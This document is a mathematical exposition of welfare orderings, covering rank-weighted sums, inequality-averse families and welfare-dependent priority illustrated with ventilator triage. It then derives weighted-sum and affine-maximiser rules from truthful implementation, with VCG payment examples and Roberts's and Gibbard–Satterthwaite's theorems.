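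Gevers, and later Udo Ebert, studied the orderings that satisfy this axiom along with strong Pareto and anonymity. For each such ordering, there is a set of positions, such as the worst-off alone, the two worst-off or everyone, for which a vector with a higher total over those positions ranks strictly higher. If the ordering must also be continuous, the set must include everyone, so vectors are ranked by their sum of utilities.

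### The lowest of several weighted sums

An observer who wants a compromise between the sum and leximin has to give up separability. Convexity, which requires that a mixture of two vectors never be worse than both, can then narrow down the many possibilities. The median violates convexity, because (0, 6, 6) and (6, 6, 0) both have a median of 6, while their average, (3, 6, 3), has a median of 3.

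The min-of-means orderings are exactly those that satisfy convexity as well as weak Pareto, continuity and invariance under a common change of origin and unit. Each ordering has a closed convex set of weight lists, and the weights in each list are non-negative and add up to 1. A vector's score is the lowest weighted sum of its utilities across these lists.

The proof adapts the hyperplane argument for weighted sums. Let S be the set of vectors at least as good as the origin. S is closed by continuity, convex by the new axiom, and closed under positive multiples because the unit is arbitrary. Such a set is an intersection of half-spaces, so some collection of weight lists λ satisfies

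u is in S exactly when λ·u ≥ 0 for every λ in the collection.

Weak Pareto makes the weights non-negative, and we can scale each list of weights λ to add up to 1. Then u is at least as good as (c, …, c) exactly when subtracting c from every entry of u gives a vector in S, which means λ·u ≥ c for every λ. The score of u is the largest such c, which is the lowest of the weighted sums λ·u.

With three people, each weight list is a point in a triangle, and the shape of the set reveals the ordering:

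| Set of weight lists | Ordering |
|---|---|
| One point | Weighted sum |
| Whole triangle | Minimum |
| Disc around the centre | Average minus a multiple of the standard deviation |
| Hexagon around the centre | Sum with larger weights on worse-off positions |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved the general theorem in 1989 for choice under uncertainty, where the weight lists are probability distributions that a cautious person considers possible. They and Elchanan Ben-Porath later applied the theorem to people.

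### Rank-weighted sums

The hexagon in the last row belongs to the generalised Gini family, which John Weymark proposed in 1981. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its corners are the six ways of assigning these weights to three people. The lowest of the six weighted sums always puts 0.6 on the worst-off person and 0.1 on the best-off. In general, if u₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest utility, the score is

λ₁u₍₁₎ + λ₂u₍₂₎ + … + λₙu₍ₙ₎, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0 and λ₁ positive.

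For three people, weights in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, from the lowest utility to the highest, give average utility multiplied by one minus the ordinary Gini coefficient. For two people the ratio is 3 : 1, which gives the earlier ordering by the higher utility plus three times the lower.

D'Aspremont and Gevers characterise rank-weighted sums by restricting translation invariance to sorted vectors. If two vectors both list utilities from lowest to highest, their ranking must not change when the same sorted vector is added to each, or when everyone's unit of utility changes by the same factor. Such additions leave everyone's position unchanged, so the axiom allows priority for the worse-off. The hyperplane argument still works among sorted vectors and, with weak Pareto, continuity and anonymity, gives one weight per position. Milnor's proof of the unweighted sum does not work here, because its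 subtractions can change people's positions.

Ebert's 1988 characterisation restricts separability instead. If the utility in some position is the same in both vectors, changing it must not affect the ranking as long as everyone keeps their position. In the earlier table, z could rise from 20 to 30 without changing the result, but not from 0 to 20. With strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and a common origin and unit, this restricted separability again implies a rank-weighted sum.

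The Pigou–Dalton principle makes the weights favour the worse-off, which neither theorem does. A small transfer from position j + 1 to position j changes the score in proportion to λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁, and the principle requires that this difference not be negative.

Sakamoto regards the Deschamps–Gevers theorem as a kind of impossibility result, since the sum ignores distribution and leximin ignores the total, and he thinks it reasonable to give up separability. Without separability, an unaffected person's utility can decide a conflict between two others, as person 3's does above. This seems acceptable if we care about relative position.

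Rankings by rank-weighted sums also don't depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility in two vectors never changes how the two are ranked. Sakamoto therefore follows Morreau and Weymark in recording the scale on which utility is measured, which allows sums of the form λ₁g(u₍₁₎) + … + λₙg(u₍ₙ₎) with g concave.

### Exponential and power families

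Requiring less invariance also allows curved functions. Suppose there are more than two people and all utilities are positive. D'Aspremont and Gevers combine results by Ebert for orderings that satisfy continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability for sorted vectors and the Pigou–Dalton principle. In the formulas below, the weights are positive, add up to 1 and do not increase from worse-off to better-off positions.

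If only a common translation is harmless, the score is either a rank-weighted sum or

−(1/k) ln(λ₁e^(−ku₍₁₎) + … + λₙe^(−ku₍ₙ₎)), with k > 0.

A higher score is better. (The online text of d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

If only a common rescaling is harmless, the score is a rank-weighted product of powers or

(λ₁u₍₁₎^r + … + λₙu₍ₙ₎^r)^(1/r), with r ≤ 1 and r ≠ 0.

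D'Aspremont and Gevers list only exponents between 0 and 1 for this formula. However, r = 1 gives a rank-weighted sum, and negative exponents also satisfy the axioms when utilities are positive. Full separability makes the weights equal, which gives the Kolm–Pollak orderings in the exponential case and the Atkinson orderings in the power case.

A two-person example with equal weights shows how k and r control the priority for the worse-off:

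| Score | (2, 8) | (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4.5 |
| Exponential, k = 0.1 | 4.56 | 4.49 |
| Exponential, k = 1 | 2.69 | 4.38 |
| Power, r = ½ | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Power, r = −1 | 3.20 | 4.44 |

Each family violates the other's invariance axiom, as the earlier examples of square roots and −e⁻ᵘ show. If we require both axioms, only the generalised Gini orderings with positive weights remain.

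### Priority that depends on overall welfare

Under the power family, a proportional fall in everyone's utility never changes the ranking. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) reject this in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* because of how hospitals ration care. Hospitals tend to give priority to the sickest patients in normal times, but in a crisis, official guidelines direct scarce equipment to the patients it is most likely to save.

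Simply switching between the average and the minimum at a welfare threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose we use the average in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and the minimum otherwise. We have one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients with chances of 0.1 and 0.5. If we use the average, we give the ventilator to the stronger patient. The chances become (0.1, 1), and welfare is their average, 0.55, so we should have used the minimum. If we use the minimum, we give the ventilator to the weaker patient. The chances become (0.2, 0.5), and welfare is their minimum, 0.2, so we should have used the average.

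Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring each vector's welfare to agree with the rule used to calculate it. They start from the min-of-means family and let the set of weight lists, Π(v), depend on welfare v. The welfare of a vector x must then satisfy

v = the lowest value of π·x among the weight lists π in Π(v).

If several values of v satisfy this, the lowest counts. Their main theorem concerns orderings of non-negative utility vectors and uses five axioms:

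- **Monotonicity.** A vector at least as high in every entry is at least as good, and a vector higher in every entry is better.
- **Continuity.**
- **Convexity.** The vectors better than a given equal vector form a convex set.
- **Mixing invariance.** If a vector ties with an equal vector, so does every mixture of the two.
- **Increasing inequality aversion.** If a vector beats an equal vector, it still does when all utilities shrink in the same proportion.

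An ordering satisfies these axioms if and only if it has such a representation in which Π(v) varies continuously and never shrinks as v rises. A larger set contains more extreme weights, so the priority for the worst-off grows as society becomes better off. Invariance under a common change of origin and unit implies the last two axioms, and would keep Π(v) the same at every level.

In one simple case, welfare is a weighted average of the mean and the minimum, with weight v on the minimum. Solving v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum gives

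v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

Now suppose there are ventilators for half of a large group of patients. As before, vulnerable patients have a chance of 0.1 and stronger ones 0.5, and a ventilator doubles either:

| Share of vulnerable patients | Who comes first | Mean | Minimum | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Vulnerable | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.456 |
| 10% | Stronger | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.441 |
| 30% | Vulnerable | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.389 |
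| 30% | Stronger | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.412 |

The best policy switches when the vulnerable share reaches 18.75%. If there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, no policy can raise the minimum, so the stronger patients always get priority.

This approach needs a scale on which particular amounts have meaning, since halving every number can change the ranking. Survival probabilities provide such a scale, but it is less clear what would provide one for well-being in general. The ordering also violates separability, so the survival chances of patients unaffected by the decision can change who gets a ventilator. In triage this is partly intended, because a crisis is a condition of the whole population.

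Echenique and colleagues also characterise the opposite pattern, in which priority for the worst-off falls as welfare rises. They suggest that we might prefer incomes of $50,000 each to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, but prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. To characterise this pattern, they reverse the inequality-aversion axiom, so that it covers proportional increases, and weaken continuity. They also require any vector containing a zero to tie with the vector in which everyone has zero.

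The weaker continuity allows abrupt changes. One of their examples ranks by the minimum until the worst-off person rises above a threshold, and by the average after that. With a threshold of 10, (10, 100) ranks below (11, 11), but (10.01, 100) ranks above (50, 50). A gain of 0.01 to the worst-off person gives the other person's 100 equal weight. An observer worried about measurement errors therefore has reason to prefer a gradual change.

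## Turning a truthful mechanism into an ordering

The orderings so far rank utilities that an observer already knows. In mechanism design, each person reports their own row of the table and may lie, and a social choice function f picks one alternative. The function only has to be implementable, meaning that some payments make honesty best for everyone. It need not rank anything or satisfy weak Pareto or continuity. Mishra and Sen prove that if f also does not depend on the names of the alternatives, it must always pick an alternative with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

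The argument assumes a finite list of at least three alternatives. Each person's values can be any numbers in an open interval, such as all the numbers strictly between 0 and 1,000. The interval may be unbounded and may differ between people, but each person has the same interval for every alternative. The possible utility vectors then fill an open box, D, in n-dimensional space. Swapping two columns of a possible profile therefore gives another possible profile, and there is always room to raise a column slightly.

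### What truthful reporting requires

Hold everyone's report fixed except person i's. Suppose f picks a when i reports the row tᵢ and b when i reports sᵢ, and let p and q be the payments to i in the two cases. Honesty is best for both types only if

tᵢ(a) + p ≥ tᵢ(b) + q and sᵢ(b) + q ≥ sᵢ(a) + p.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

sᵢ(b) − sᵢ(a) ≥ tᵢ(b) − tᵢ(a).

So a change in one person's report can move the choice from a to b only if b's advantage over a for that person does not fall. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, call this condition weak monotonicity. The earlier rule that maximises the lowest utility violates this condition. When person 1's row changed from (1, 4, 2) to (10, 20, 10), the choice moved from b to c, even though c's advantage over b fell from −2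 to −10.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that on some domains, including the one where values can be any non-negative numbers, every weakly monotone rule is implementable. Weak monotonicity is therefore a convenient test for a given rule on these domains, but it doesn't provide a formula for the rules that pass.

The formula comes from a consequence of weak monotonicity that covers changes by several people at once. Roberts called it positive association of differences. Suppose f picks a, and everyone's report then changes so that, for each person, a gains more than every other alternative (or loses less). Then f must still pick a. For example, suppose f picks a before these changes:

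| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Person 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 2 → 0 |

Person 1's value for a rises by 2, and their values for b and c rise by 1. Person 2's value for a falls by 1, and their values for b and c fall by 2. To show that f still picks a, we change one person's values at a time. After person 1's change, a switch from a to b or c would violate weak monotonicity, because b and c both gained less than a for person 1. Person 2's change can't change the choice either, because b and c both fell by more than a. With more people, we repeat this step for each person.

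Positive association is weaker than weak monotonicity. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"*, give an example with one buyer and three identical units. The buyer gets nothing if neither the first nor the third unit would add to their utility, and gets all three units otherwise. A buyer for whom the units add 0, 1 and 0 gets nothing, while one for whom they add 0.01, 0 and 0 gets all three. This violates weak monotonicity because the second buyer values three units less than the first does. But positive association never applies when the buyer gets nothing. It would require the value of getting nothing to rise relative to the value of getting one unit, so the first unit's value would have to fall below zero, which the example doesn't allow.

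Even so, the derivation of the ordering uses only positive association and neutrality. Payments drop out of the argument until the ordering is complete.

### Choice sets

Suppose a rule picks the alternative with the highest weighted sum of utilities, with weight 2 for person 1 and 1 for person 2. If a has the column (0, 0), b has (1, 4) and c has (2, 2), then b and c both score 6, and the rule has to pick one of them, say b. Reading the ranking directly from this choice would put (1, 4) above (2, 2), although the rule gives them the same score.

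Mishra and Sen therefore look at what happens when an alternative becomes slightly better for everyone. An alternative is in the choice set C(t) if f picks it whenever every entry in its column increases, however slightly, and the other columns stay as they are in t. In the example, the rule picks c after any such increase in c's column, and the same is true of b, so the choice set is {b, c}.

The alternative that f picks always belongs to the choice set, because raising its column alone makes it gain more than every other alternative. So the choice set is never empty. Positive association also means that we need to check only small increases, since if f picks an alternative after a small increase, it still picks it after a larger one.

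Neutrality requires the choice set to move with the columns when we reorder them. If C(t) contains a but not b, and the two alternatives swap columns, the new choice set must contain b but not a. In Mishra and Sen's example, a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park has no preference beyond what residents report. Neutrality has to apply to choice sets because f cannot treat all alternatives alike. If a and b have identical columns, swapping them changes nothing, yet f can pick only one of them.

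### Independence of other columns

Binary independence was an axiom for functionals, but for choice sets it follows from the incentives. Suppose two profiles, t and s, agree on a's column and on b's column but may differ elsewhere. The claim is that if a is in C(t) and b is in C(s), then a is also in C(s).

Let ε be a small positive number, and let "raising a column by ε" mean adding ε to every entry. Start from s, raise a's column by 6ε and b's by 3ε, and call the result r. We can work out what f picks in r by elimination:

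1. f does not pick a third alternative, c. If it did, it would still pick c after we raised c's column by ε and returned a's column to its original level. But b is in C(s), so f picks b if we start from s and raise b's column alone by ε. From there, raising b's column by another 2ε and c's by ε leads to the same profile. b gains the most in this step, so f would have to pick b there.

2. f does not pick b. If it did, it would still pick b after we raised b's column by another ε and lowered each column other than a's and b's to the smaller of its entries in s and t, person by person. But a is in C(t), so f picks a if we start from t and raise a's column alone by ε. From there, raising a's column by 5ε and b's by 4ε, and lowering the others, leads to the same profile. f would have to pick a there.

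3. So f picks a in r. It still picks a if we return b's column to its original level and raise a's by another ε. In s, then, raising a's column alone by 7ε is enough for f to pick a. Since ε can be as small as we like, a is in C(s).

The same argument, with a and b swapped and s and t swapped, shows that b is in C(t). Therefore, if C(t) contains a but not b, C(s) cannot contain b. If C(t) contains both, C(s) contains both or neither.

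### From choice sets to a ranking of vectors

We can now rank utility vectors. A vector u ranks strictly above v if, in some profile, an alternative with column u is in the choice set and an alternative with column v is not. The two vectors tie if, in some profile, alternatives with columns u and v are both in the choice set.

The definition works only if no two profiles give conflicting answers. When the same two alternatives have the columns u and v in both profiles, binary independence rules out a conflict. When the alternatives differ, neutrality reduces the problem to that case. Suppose a has u and b has v in the first profile, while c has u and d has v in the second. We can reorder the columns of the first profile so that c has u and d has v. By neutrality, the choice set changes in the same way, so binary independence now applies to c and d. The axioms of the welfarism theorem did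 not include neutrality, so its proof needed a chain of five tables for this step.

Neutrality also implies that every vector ties with itself. If two alternatives have identical columns, swapping them leaves the profile unchanged, so the choice set contains both or neither.

The ranking is complete. For any u and v in D, there is a profile made up only of copies of these two vectors. Its choice set is nonempty, so either u and v tie or one ranks strictly higher.

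The proof of transitivity uses a third alternative. Suppose u ranks at least as high as v, and v at least as high as w. Take a profile that contains all three vectors, with extra copies of u if there are more than three alternatives. The choice set contains an alternative with column u, v or w. If it contains one with w, it must contain one with v, since otherwise w would rank strictly above v. Likewise, if it contains one with v, it must contain one with u. So the choice set always contains an alternative with column u, and u ranks at least as high as w.

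We could not have built this profile with only two alternatives. Majority voting between two alternatives is implementable without payments, but the relation it induces has the same cycles as before.

Since f always picks from the choice set, no other column in the profile beats the one it picks. But the ordering doesn't show how f breaks ties. Suppose f picks person 1's favourite alternative, breaking ties in favour of the one person 2 likes most. This rule is implementable without payments, and its choice set contains all of person 1's favourites, including those person 2 dislikes. The induced ordering is therefore a plain dictatorship of person 1, not the lexicographic ordering that compares person 2's utility when person 1's is equal.

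### Three properties from incentives

The induced ordering satisfies the three axioms that characterise weighted sums, and each follows from positive association.

For weak Pareto, suppose u is higher than v for everyone. We start with a profile in which every column is v, and let b be the alternative that f picks. If we raise b's column to u, b gains more than the others, so f still picks it. If we also raise another alternative's column by less than the gap between v and u, b's gain is still the largest for everyone, and f still picks b. The other alternative is therefore outside the choice set, and u ranks strictly above v. This holds even if the designer doesn't want to make people better off. A rule that picked an alternative everyone liked less than another would have to drop its choice after some change in the reports that favoured that choice, and no payments could then keep people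 honest.

To prove translation invariance, we fill a profile with copies of u and v, then add the same vector z to every column. If an alternative was in the original choice set, f picked it after a small increase in its column. We now add z to every column and raise that alternative's column a little further. The alternative gains z plus a bit more while the others gain only z, so f still picks it, and it is in the new choice set. Subtracting z shows the reverse, so the choice set is the same in both profiles.

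The entries of z can differ between people because positive association compares each person's gain from one alternative only with the same person's gains from others. If someone's value for every alternative rises by 100, their best report does not change. An observer who can compare utility levels may think this change matters for fairness, but a neutral rule that responded to it could not be implementable.

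The proof of continuity starts by showing that if u ranks strictly above w, then u also ranks at least as high as w + ε for some small positive ε, where w + ε is w with ε added to every entry. We give a the column u and every other alternative the column w, so that only a is in the choice set. Since b is outside the choice set, there is a small ε such that f does not pick b even after we raise b's column by ε. f does not pick a third alternative c either. If it did, it would also pick c after we returned b's column to w and raised c's by any positive amount, so c would have been in the original choice set. f therefore picks a, and u ranks at least as high as w + ε.

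Suppose a sequence of vectors, each at least as good as u, converges to w. If u ranked strictly above w, it would rank at least as high as w + ε for some ε. But vectors far enough along the sequence give everyone less utility than w + ε, so by weak Pareto u would rank strictly above them, which contradicts the assumption that each is at least as good as u. Therefore w is at least as good as u.

Suppose instead that every vector in the sequence is at most as good as u. If w ranked strictly above u, it would rank at least as high as u + ε. Subtracting ε/2 from both would leave w − ε/2 at least as good as u + ε/2, which beats u by weak Pareto. Vectors far enough along the sequence give everyone more utility than w − ε/2 does, so they would also beat u, contradicting the assumption.

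### Weighted sums on an open convex domain

If values can be any real numbers, the whole-space theorem now gives the weights. But if values are bounded, its proof can rely on vectors outside the domain. For example, suppose all values are strictly between 0 and 1. To compare (0.9, 0.1) with (0.2, 0.7), the earlier proof would compare (0.7, −0.6) with the origin, and both are outside the domain.

Mishra and Sen prove that the theorem still holds for any open convex set D of vectors, even though translation invariance then applies only when the translated vectors are also in D.

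The proof fixes a vector z in D and uses it in place of the origin. Let S be the set of vectors in D that are at least as good as z.

1. Midpoints stay in S. Let x and y be in S, with midpoint m. D is convex, so m is in D. Suppose z ranked strictly above m. Then x and y would both rank strictly above m as well. Adding half of y − x to x gives m, and adding it to m gives y. By translation invariance, m would rank strictly above y, a contradiction. The translation used here only moves points along the segment from x to y, so it never leaves D.

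2. S is convex. Repeated halving reaches every point that divides the segment in a ratio such as 1 : 3 or 5 : 3, where the two parts add up to a power of 2. These points come as close as we like to any other point on the segment, and S contains its limits in D by continuity. The set of vectors strictly worse than z is also convex. The midpoint argument works in the same way, and because this set is open, we can move an endpoint slightly so that halving reaches exactly the point we want.

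3. A hyperplane supplies the weights. As before, weak Pareto puts z on the boundary of S, so there are weights λ, not all zero, such that λ·x ≥ λ·z for every x in S.

4. No weight is negative. The earlier argument still works if we raise z's entries by tiny amounts, which keeps the new vector in D.

5. A higher weighted sum ranks strictly higher. Suppose λ·x > λ·z but z ranks strictly above x. Draw the line from x to z and continue it slightly beyond z, to a point z′. Since D is open, there is room for this. The weighted sum of z′ is lower than that of z, so z′ is not in S. x and z′ are then both strictly worse than z, and by step 2 so is every point between them. But z is between them, and it cannot be worse than itself. If x and z tied, we could lower x slightly to make it strictly worse than z while keeping its weighted sum higher, which leads to the same contradiction.

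6. Equal weighted sums tie. If λ·x = λ·z, raising all the entries of x slightly makes it better than z, and lowering them slightly makes it worse. By continuity, x ties with z.

7. The weights are the same at every point. So far they might depend on z. Take another vector z* in D. Because D is open, a small enough ball around z and an equally small ball around z* both fit inside it. Adding z* − z moves the first ball onto the second without changing any rankings, so the vectors that tie with z and those that tie with z* lie on parallel hyperplanes. Parallel hyperplanes have the same weights, up to a common multiplier.

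Because of the last step, small translations suffice. The ordering near one point determines the trade-offs everywhere, so we never have to compare distant vectors with a common origin. In the earlier example with three columns, the tie between (1, 4) and (2, 2) is enough to recover the weights, since it implies that λ₁ + 4λ₂ = 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ and therefore λ₁ = 2λ₂.

### The characterisation of neutral rules

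Because the box of possible utility vectors is open and convex, the preceding results together imply that if f is neutral and implementable, then there are non-negative weights, not all zero, such that in every profile f picks an alternative with the highest weighted sum of values. When values are unbounded, this is the neutral case of a theorem Roberts published in 1979.

The result rules out many orderings that appeal to people who care about distribution. No payments would keep people honest if a planner picked the project with the highest minimum value, the highest product of positive values or the highest rank-weighted sum with unequal weights, even though each of these rules is neutral and anonymous and satisfies weak Pareto. The remaining rules include dictatorships, which give zero weight to everyone except the dictator.

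This restriction applies to which project the planner picks, not to who ends up with how much money. Payments leave some room for redistribution.

### Payments that make honesty best

For the converse, we need payments that make people report truthfully when f maximises a weighted sum. The standard ones are the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed for equal weights. With unequal weights, a person i with positive weight receives

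pᵢ(t) = (1/λᵢ) × [the sum of λⱼtⱼ(f(t)) over all other people j] − hᵢ,

where hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the other people's reports. Person i's value for the chosen alternative plus this payment equals the alternative's whole weighted sum divided by λᵢ, minus hᵢ. i cannot influence hᵢ, so honesty is best because, as with the unweighted sum, it makes this total as large as possible.

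This example uses weights of 2 and 1 and the three columns below. Both hᵢ are zero for now, so person 1 receives half of person 2's value for the chosen alternative, and person 2 receives twice person 1's value.

| Alternative | Column | Weighted sum | Person 1's value plus payment | Person 2's value plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 1) | 7 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| b | (1, 4) | 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
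| c | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Honest reports lead to a, and neither person gains by lying. Person 2 prefers b and could obtain it by reporting a value of 6 for b instead of 4, which would raise b's weighted sum to 8. But the payment to person 2 would then fall from 6 to 2, reducing person 2's total from 7 to 6. Exaggerating the value of c would also leave person 2 with a total of 6. Person 1 would get 3 instead of 3.5 by moving the choice to b or c.

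These payments cost the designer 6.5. A common way to avoid such costs is to set hᵢ equal to the highest weighted sum that the others could achieve without i, divided by λᵢ. Here h₁ is 4/2 = 2, because person 2 values b at 4, and h₂ is 2 × 3 = 6, because person 1 values a at 3. Person 1 now pays 1.5 and person 2 pays nothing:

| Choice | Payment to person 1 | Person 1's total | Payment to person 2 | Person 2's total |
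|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Each person pays for the loss that their report causes the other. If only person 2's report counted, f would pick b. Person 1's report changes the choice to a, which lowers person 2's value by 3. The weights convert this loss into a payment of 1.5 by person 1. Person 2's report doesn't change the choice, because a is person 1's favourite, so person 2 pays nothing.

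Once the designer has chosen hᵢ, the payments of people with positive weight are fixed. For example, with person 2's report held fixed, f never picks c for types of person 1 who value it little enough. Among these types, f picks a if person 1 values a at more than 1.5 above b, and picks b if the difference is less than 1.5. If the charge for a were more than 1.5 above the charge for b, a type just above this threshold would lie to get b, and if the gap were less than 1.5, a type just below would lie to get a. The charge for a must therefore be exactly 1.5 higher than the charge for b, as it is in the second table. Mishra and Sen note that this uniqueness holds because each person's possible types form a connected set.

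### Ties and people with zero weight

The formula divides by λᵢ, so it doesn't cover people with zero weight. They don't affect the weighted sums, but they could still affect how f breaks ties. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) gives an example with two people. f picks person 1's favourite alternative and breaks ties by picking the one person 2 likes least. This always maximises the weighted sum with weights 1 and 0, but person 2 has a reason to misreport that no payments can remove.

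The rule satisfies positive association. If f picks a, and a then gains more utility than every other alternative for every person, a becomes person 1's only favourite, so f picks it again. The rule is also neutral, since its choice set consists of all of person 1's favourites. So although positive association and neutrality imply that f maximises a weighted sum, they do not quite imply that f is implementable.

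A simple remedy is to break ties without using the reports of people with zero weight. In the lecture slides *CS 6001*, Nath states this as a separate condition and proves that it is sufficient. People with zero weight then have no influence and need no payments, so they cannot gain by lying. When everyone has positive weight, f can break ties in any way, even by using the reports, because each person's value plus payment is the same under all the alternatives with the highest weighted sum.

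The remedy is slightly stronger than necessary. Carbajal and colleagues explain that the reports of people with zero weight can break ties if the tie-breaking rule is implementable. In their example, f could pick whichever of person 1's favourites person 2 likes most, which would give person 2 no reason to lie. The exact converse of Mishra and Sen's theorem is therefore that a rule maximising a weighted sum is implementable if, for any fixed reports by the people with positive weight, the remaining choice is implementable for everyone else.

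### Anonymity and the efficient rule

The weights so far can favour some people over others. Suppose everyone has the same interval of possible values and f is anonymous, meaning that exchanging two people's rows never changes the choice. Then exchanging rows doesn't change the choice set either. Every vector therefore ties with its permutations, as with functionals, and all the weights are equal.

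An implementable, neutral and anonymous rule must therefore pick an alternative with the highest total value. Economists call such a rule efficient, because total value here is an amount of money. No one has zero weight, so every way of breaking ties is compatible with truthful reporting.

In the example with columns (3, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2), the totals are 4, 5 and 4, so the choice changes from a to b. Under the second kind of payment, person 2 now pays 2, because without person 2's report f would pick a, which is worth 3 to person 1, while b is worth only 1. Person 1 pays nothing.

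### When values start at zero

In some applications, people can value an alternative at zero but never less, and the possible values form the interval [0, H), where H may be infinite. This domain is not open, because a zero entry in a vector cannot be lowered, so the hyperplane proof does not apply directly. Mishra and Sen show that if f is implementable, neutral and anonymous, it must still be the efficient rule.

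The construction of the ordering carries over because it only raises columns slightly, exchanges them, or takes the smaller of two entries for each person, all of which are possible in this domain. Weak Pareto, anonymity and translation invariance also carry over. Milnor's argument then gives the unweighted sum without continuity or hyperplanes. Each step subtracts the smaller of two corresponding entries from both, which leaves one at zero and the other at zero or above, so the vectors stay in the domain. If the two vectors have equal sums, both end at the origin, so they tie. An interval such as all numbers above 5 would not work, because the procedure has to be able to reach zero.

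Vectors with different sums need some care. To compare (0, 8) with (3, 3), the earlier proof would subtract 1 from each entry of the first, which gives (−1, 7), outside the domain. We can run the subtractions directly instead:

| Step | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 8) | (3, 3) |
| Subtract (0, 3) | (0, 5) | (3, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 5) | (0, 3) |
| Subtract (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

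The vectors (0, 2) and (1, 1) have the same sum, so they tie. By weak Pareto, (1, 1) ranks above (0, 0), so (0, 2) does too, and therefore (0, 8) ranks above (3, 3). The same steps work for any number of people. They always end in a comparison between the origin and a vector that ties with an equal division of the difference between the original two vectors' sums.

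## Removing neutrality: the full theorem on affine maximisers

A city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park may want to take their costs into account, but a neutral rule has to treat the three projects alike. One way to include a cost is to subtract a fixed charge from the weighted sum of people's values. An affine maximiser is a social choice function that picks an alternative x with the highest value of

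λ₁t₁(x) + … + λₙtₙ(x) − κ(x),

where the weights λ are non-negative and not all zero, and the charge κ(x) does not depend on anyone's report. A negative charge favours an alternative. Carbajal and colleagues suggest that this term can represent social values that people's own preferences leave out, such as the welfare of future generations. Only differences between charges matter, since adding 5 to all of them never changes the choice.

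The running example has two people with weights 2 and 1, and three alternatives, a, b and c. Alternative a has a charge of 6, and the other two have none.

### Roberts's theorem

Suppose there are finitely many alternatives, at least three, and each person may value each alternative at any real number. Suppose also that f satisfies non-imposition, meaning that f picks each alternative at some profile. Roberts proved in 1979 that if f is implementable, it is an affine maximiser.

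The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments still make honesty best if we replace each alternative's weighted sum with its score, which is the weighted sum minus the charge:

| Alternative | Column | Score | Person 1 pays | Person 1's total | Person 2 pays | Person 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 3) | 13 − 6 = 7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| b | (3, 0) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

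Honest reports lead to a, which is best for both people after the payments. Without person 1, for example, f would pick c, which would score 4, while a would score 3 − 6 = −3. Person 1's report therefore lowers the score from the other terms by 7, and dividing by person 1's weight of 2 gives a payment of 3.5. If a had no charge, f would still pick it, but person 1 would pay only 0.5 and person 2 nothing.

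Roberts also asserted the converse, that every affine maximiser is implementable. As in the neutral case, this can fail when people with zero weight influence how f breaks ties. Carbajal and colleagues repair the converse by applying the theorem again to the smaller rule by which these people's reports select among the tied alternatives. If their reports can lead to three or more of the tied alternatives, the smaller rule must itself be an affine maximiser, with the same condition on its own ties. If their reports can lead to only two, the smaller rule must be implementable. Carbajal and colleagues report that Rozenshtrum had noticed both the problem and this solution in 1999.

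The theorem requires at least three alternatives because many more rules are implementable when there are only two. Suppose f picks x over y whenever the sum of the cubes of people's gains from having x instead of y is positive. If these gains are 3, −2 and −2, the cubes sum to 27 − 8 − 8 = 11, so f picks x even though the gains themselves sum to −1. This rule is implementable because, with the other reports fixed, each person's gain has a threshold above which f picks x, and charging them that threshold when f picks x makes it best for them to report honestly.

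We cannot extend the rule to three alternatives by comparing them in pairs, because the comparisons can form a cycle. Let x have the column (1, 1, −4), y have (−2, 3, −2) and z have (0, 0, 0). Then x beats y by 11, y beats z by 11, and z beats x by 62. Non-imposition rules out the trivial extension in which f never picks z and uses the cubes to decide between x and y.

### Truthful rules without payments

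In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a counterpart of Roberts's theorem for rules without payments. If people may have any preferences and f can pick at least three alternatives, honesty is always best for everyone under such a rule only if f is a dictatorship. Payments therefore enlarge the set of truthful rules from dictatorships to affine maximisers.

We can derive the older theorem from Roberts's. A rule that is truthful without payments is implementable with every payment equal to zero, so by Roberts's theorem it must be an affine maximiser. (If the rule accepts only rankings, we first convert each row of utilities into a ranking, breaking ties alphabetically.) Anyone with positive weight can make the rule choose any alternative by reporting a large enough value for it, whatever the charges and the other reports. Since payments are always zero, honesty is best for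 this person only if the rule picks one of their favourites. If two people had positive weight, the rule would have to do this for both, which is impossible when they have different favourites. So only one person can have positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

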